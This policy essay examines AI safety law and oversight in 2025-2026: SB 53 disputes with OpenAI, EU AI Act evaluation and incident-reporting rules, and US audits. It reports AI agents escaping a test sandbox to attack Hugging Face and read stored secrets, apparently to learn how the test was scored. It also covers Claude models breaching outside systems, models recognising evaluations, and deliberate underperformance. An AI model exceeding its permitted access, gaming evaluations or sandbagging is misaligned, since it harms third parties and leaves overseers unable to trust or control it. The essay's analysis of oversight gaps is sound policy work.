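OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which meant it might enable serious cyberattacks. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

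The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this ability.

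The dispute is about both interpretation and fact. The Midas Project argues that the high cybersecurity rating was enough to require the safeguards, regardless of how autonomous the model was. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

On OpenAI's reading, whether GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the company's threshold depends on the model's autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on a benchmark of autonomous work. This does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the threshold, since a model can lead a benchmark and still fall below it, but it makes a confident denial harder to accept.

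A court could resolve the ambiguity for or against OpenAI. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they are also reluctant to punish a defendant for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear. If the second approach prevails, vague drafting will be a good defence under SB 53, and companies will have more reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

The timing also counts against OpenAI. It explained its reading of the framework in the safety report that accompanied the model, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. The parties disagree about whether this explanation clarified the rule or changed it. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework with its reasons only if the rule had changed.

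The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public finding or fine appears to have followed by early December. For now, OpenAI's own interpretation of its promise is the only authoritative one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because the law essentially requires only that a company adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

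In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations, under the new Frontier Governance Framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a tier from one to three in each of four risk areas. The safety reports for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. They assess the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

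This complaint is simpler than the first because anyone can check that the tiers are missing. OpenAI might have assigned tiers without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be over whether it had to publish them. The company says it is "confident" in its compliance and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. That would make the document a summary of existing practice, but the text, as Forlini reports it, describes something the company will do for every model. Having two documents was supposed to make the legal duties clearer, but it has led to a new argument about which one OpenAI follows.

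### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. The heading does not name SB 53.

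SB 53 could still support the state's case, because a practice that violates another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. But the older laws have advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty section provides for fines, whereas the state is also seeking an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The older laws also do not require the state to show that anyone risked a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines.

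Part of the case nonetheless rests on allegedly broken promises. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". An AI developer could protect itself against such claims by promising little, as American companies did in their privacy policies.

The public nuisance claim is harder to avoid in this way. It concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing allegedly created, so a company that had promised nothing could face it too. If the claim succeeds, developers will have less to gain from vague frameworks. They might want precise ones, to show a court that they had taken sensible precautions.

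No court has ruled on these allegations. A separate lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brings claims under that law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The plaintiffs are nonprofits, which cannot sue for penalties under SB 53.

### Is transparency enough?

Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that because AI changes so fast, lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose what they do, so that later laws can build on better information. The study calls the law "a critical first step" and says it should not be the last. California still has to decide how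 detailed frameworks must be, and it needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

The study is well informed, but its contributors are involved in the subject. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Cuéllar worked on both. Since the study was finished, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

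ARI also calls SB 53 a good first step, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest, but it objects to making the law a national standard. It quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". It argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law sets no minimum for what companies promise. A company that finds a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, unless its own framework says so. ARI would also give a federal agency the power to update the rules and respond to emergencies.

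The events of 2026 support both assessments. The Midas Project could not have made either of its complaints without published frameworks, so transparency has already helped outsiders find apparent gaps between promises and releases. But they could find only gaps visible in public documents. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which no one could have learned from reading its frameworks.

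The Carnegie study says SB 53's approach gives government bodies the power to verify what companies say. California has made some effort to build the capacity to do this. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver et al., 2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But according to the state's complaint, when his office investigated OpenAI, the company answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The state now accuses the company of obstruction, as *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports. ARI has the better argument here, because an investigator who arrives after an incident and struggles to get documents is a poor substitute for routine checks.

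## Evaluations, audits and incident reports, 2025 to 2026

Regulators can check AI developers routinely through evaluations or audits. An evaluation tests a model. An audit, as most American laws and bills use the word, checks whether a company has followed a set of rules, which may be its own. The EU requires evaluations of the most powerful models, and Illinois has passed a law requiring audits. The EU and California also require companies to report some incidents.

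### The EU's duty to evaluate

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers can use the Code of Practice to show compliance until a European standard exists. More than twenty companies have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and Kodama and Chen note that it may receive more requests for information.

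An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a rigorous evaluation. The result should be accurate within the test, be a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. Evaluators must give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products, and they must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it.

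Evaluators should get deep access to the model and, in most cases, 20 business days to evaluate it. Where appropriate, they should also get its standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. They also need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

The Code sets conditions on both exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluation. A company that finds no suitable evaluator qualifies only if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

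To skip outside evaluation on the grounds that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, a company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference that could materially raise the risk.

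A company could abuse such an exception by comparing each model with a slightly weaker predecessor, so that many small steps added up to a large one that no outsider had examined. The Code blocks this by requiring that the earlier model either went through the full risk assessment itself or was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The second option is weaker, because some of those older models never had an assessment of this kind.

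Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safety measures, take a model off the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Models on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply. Uuk puts the AI Office's staff at more than 125, with a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. That is large compared with the American federal office that supervises research ethics boards.

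### What a test result can prove

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 1% of attempts, and evaluators let it try 50 times. The chance that they see no success is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so they will probably report that the model cannot do it. A criminal who ran the same model 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed.

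If a model fails all n attempts, a statistical rule of thumb lets evaluators conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3/n. Fifty failures rule out only rates above about 6%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. Even 300 failures apply only to one way of using the model, and someone with better tools or more computing power may get better results.

An evaluation can therefore establish that a model can do something, but not that it can't, since the model may fail only because the evaluators did not find the right approach. The Code's demands on time, access and skill make this less likely, but a law that treats a model's failure on a test as proof of safety still assumes more than the test can show.

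Models can also recognise tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one random test and one random real conversation, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they may well have closed that gap.

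Recognising a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

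The Code defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, and it requires evaluators to use techniques that minimise the risk of this. But there is no agreed way to prove that a model did not detect an evaluation. Deliberate underperformance could undermine the exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, because the model would look safer on the benchmarks and might escape outside evaluation.

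Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. When Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, their instructions described the exercise as a simulation. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Under the Code, the developer selects the evaluation methods, decides how much risk is acceptable and appoints the outside evaluators. In an open letter that Uuk summarises in his newsletter, several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and evaluation results. The Commission could already verify some of these claims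 by using its power to test models, but it has not announced any such test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the best-known evaluation failure of 2026, the models being tested escaped containment. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more experimental model used only for internal research. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests ran in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards disabled so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The models worked as agents, able to take actions on a computer by themselves. They exploited an unknown flaw in a software tool to escape the sandbox, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

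*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's monitoring tools. OpenAI considers all this a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

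One of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from the sandbox. On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around the network, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

Under Article 55, a provider must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

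- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody died in the break-in. Serious harm to property is probably the closest fit, but it is unclear whether stolen code and passwords qualify. The law firm points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

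The Code is more helpful, giving companies five days to make an initial report on "a serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An attack on 41 servers easily fits the five-day category. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail, so a company could argue that it has no duty to report a breach that causes no serious harm to property.

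The warnings in May and June probably created no such duty. They look like what the Code calls near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code's rules on incident reporting mention near misses only as background for a report on a serious incident. Aviation regulators have long collected reports of near misses, because there are many more of them than crashes.

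OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the law required this, but warn that it may not require a report next time. The "RubyGems" incident suggests that they are right to worry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

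A company is therefore the first to decide whether its own failure was serious. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to make reporting easier with a template and has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That statement gives companies one less reason to stay silent, but the definition of a serious incident is still vague.

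### Does the AI Act cover research?

The EU AI Act may not apply to the OpenAI research model that the company says drove most of the intrusion, because the model was for internal use only. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market.

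The Commission may be able to rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Officials could argue that a company with models on the European market failed to assess the risks of its internal research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter made this argument to Bloomberg. But the duty concerns models the Act covers, so the Commission has to connect the failure to one of those. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack may help it do so in this case. It would be harder if an incident involved only an unreleased research model.

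The exemption is sensible for university groups, which might otherwise need lawyers before they could train an experimental model. But for the leading companies, it makes the Act weakest at a stage when developers switch safeguards off and do not yet know what a model can do. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises doubt about how well the Act covers models that escape from a test.

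The Commission is also looking into Anthropic, whose Claude model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

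Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January.

California's law handles unreleased models better. Its duties apply once a developer has begun training a large enough model, whether or not the model is on sale. Large developers must also report to the state every three months, unless they agree on another schedule, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

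But California's definition of an incident is narrower than the EU's. In Kodama and Chen's summary, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls. The Hugging Face attack might qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just getting past its defences. The law excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, so this exclusion probably does not apply.

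### Testing before release in the United States

No federal statute requires developers to evaluate their models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But within weeks the government used export controls against two Anthropic models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice.

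This gives the US government more influence over releases than the EU has so far used. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders cannot judge whether the testing is any good without knowing what officials test for or what result would stop a release.

In September 2026 the White House also reached a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for these controls, and it will aim to have an independent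 board committee meet to review compliance. The agreed deadlines do not include one for the auditors to finish their work.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more demanding bills before Congress, none of them enacted. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

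| Bill (none enacted) | Who would check the models | What would happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

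The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for some unintended harm that their models do to third parties. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed in Europe. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by January, when a new Congress meets.

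### What an auditor certifies

An Illinois law requires independent audits to confirm that companies comply with their own standards, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*. This fits Michael Power's prediction that auditors will mostly check procedures and records.

If a company's framework promises five tests for hacking ability before each release, an auditor can confirm from the records that staff ran all five, and the company passes. It would also pass if the tests were too weak to identify a dangerous model, or if the model had detected that it was being tested. Illinois has reshaped independent verification into a check on whether companies keep their promises. That still constrains them more than California's law does, because an auditor will look for broken promises every year.

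New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation. NYU Stern attributes the removal largely to industry influence. In Massachusetts, *Senate No. 3224*, a bill that is not law, would require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. They would also have to update a report on catastrophic risk at least every 180 days and compare each risk with its previous level.

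A stricter Massachusetts proposal would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess the models themselves every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supported the proposal, while Google and OpenAI objected. OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois law and wrote to legislators in August that Massachusetts should copy that law, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a news digest that relies on The Information. As of September, a conference committee had yet to decide whether to keep the proposal.

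OpenAI accepted an annual audit of its procedures but opposed more frequent tests of its models. Power would expect this, but a less cynical explanation is that good evaluations take weeks and few people can do them, so a four-month cycle could produce hurried tests that provide little information.

The EU's Code is the main evidence against Power's argument, since it requires outsiders to test the model as well as check the paperwork. How well this works depends on how the company treats those outsiders.

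An auditor's financial dependence on a developer is the hardest kind to see. The Code requires an outside evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, but does not specify how large a fee would create such dependence. Under the Massachusetts audit and the White House accord, the developer hires its own auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. None of the dated commitments under the accord requires a company to disclose the fee or publish the auditor's findings.

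The Code's written rules on information and access are strong, though they repeatedly require only "adequate" or "appropriate" access. The Code also forbids companies from storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder for developers to learn the test questions in advance. In practice, outside evaluators have often had only limited access, which makes their results less reliable.

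Opponents of the Illinois law, including the trade group NetChoice, argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, no auditing methods and no accepted safety standards. NYU Stern calls this argument weak. It is also somewhat circular, since few people will train for a profession that has no clients. Companies began to hire financial auditors before those auditors had agreed methods. A legal requirement creates demand for auditors, and even poor early audits give later auditors something to criticise and improve.

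There are already signs of improvement. Anthropic is giving a METR team access similar to its own employees', and is discussing arrangements with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's investigation of the July break-in covered how the agents reasoned and worked together, which a check of OpenAI's written policies could not have revealed. But such access and investigations depend on the company's consent. A developer with something to hide can refuse, and would probably choose an auditor who asks for less.

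New York's hiring audit requirement is still poorly enforced after more than two years, which suggests that auditing may not mature by itself. Financial auditing improved partly because investors lost money when accounts were false, and because courts and regulators punished auditors who had approved them. An AI auditor who certifies an unsafe model faces no comparable penalty yet.
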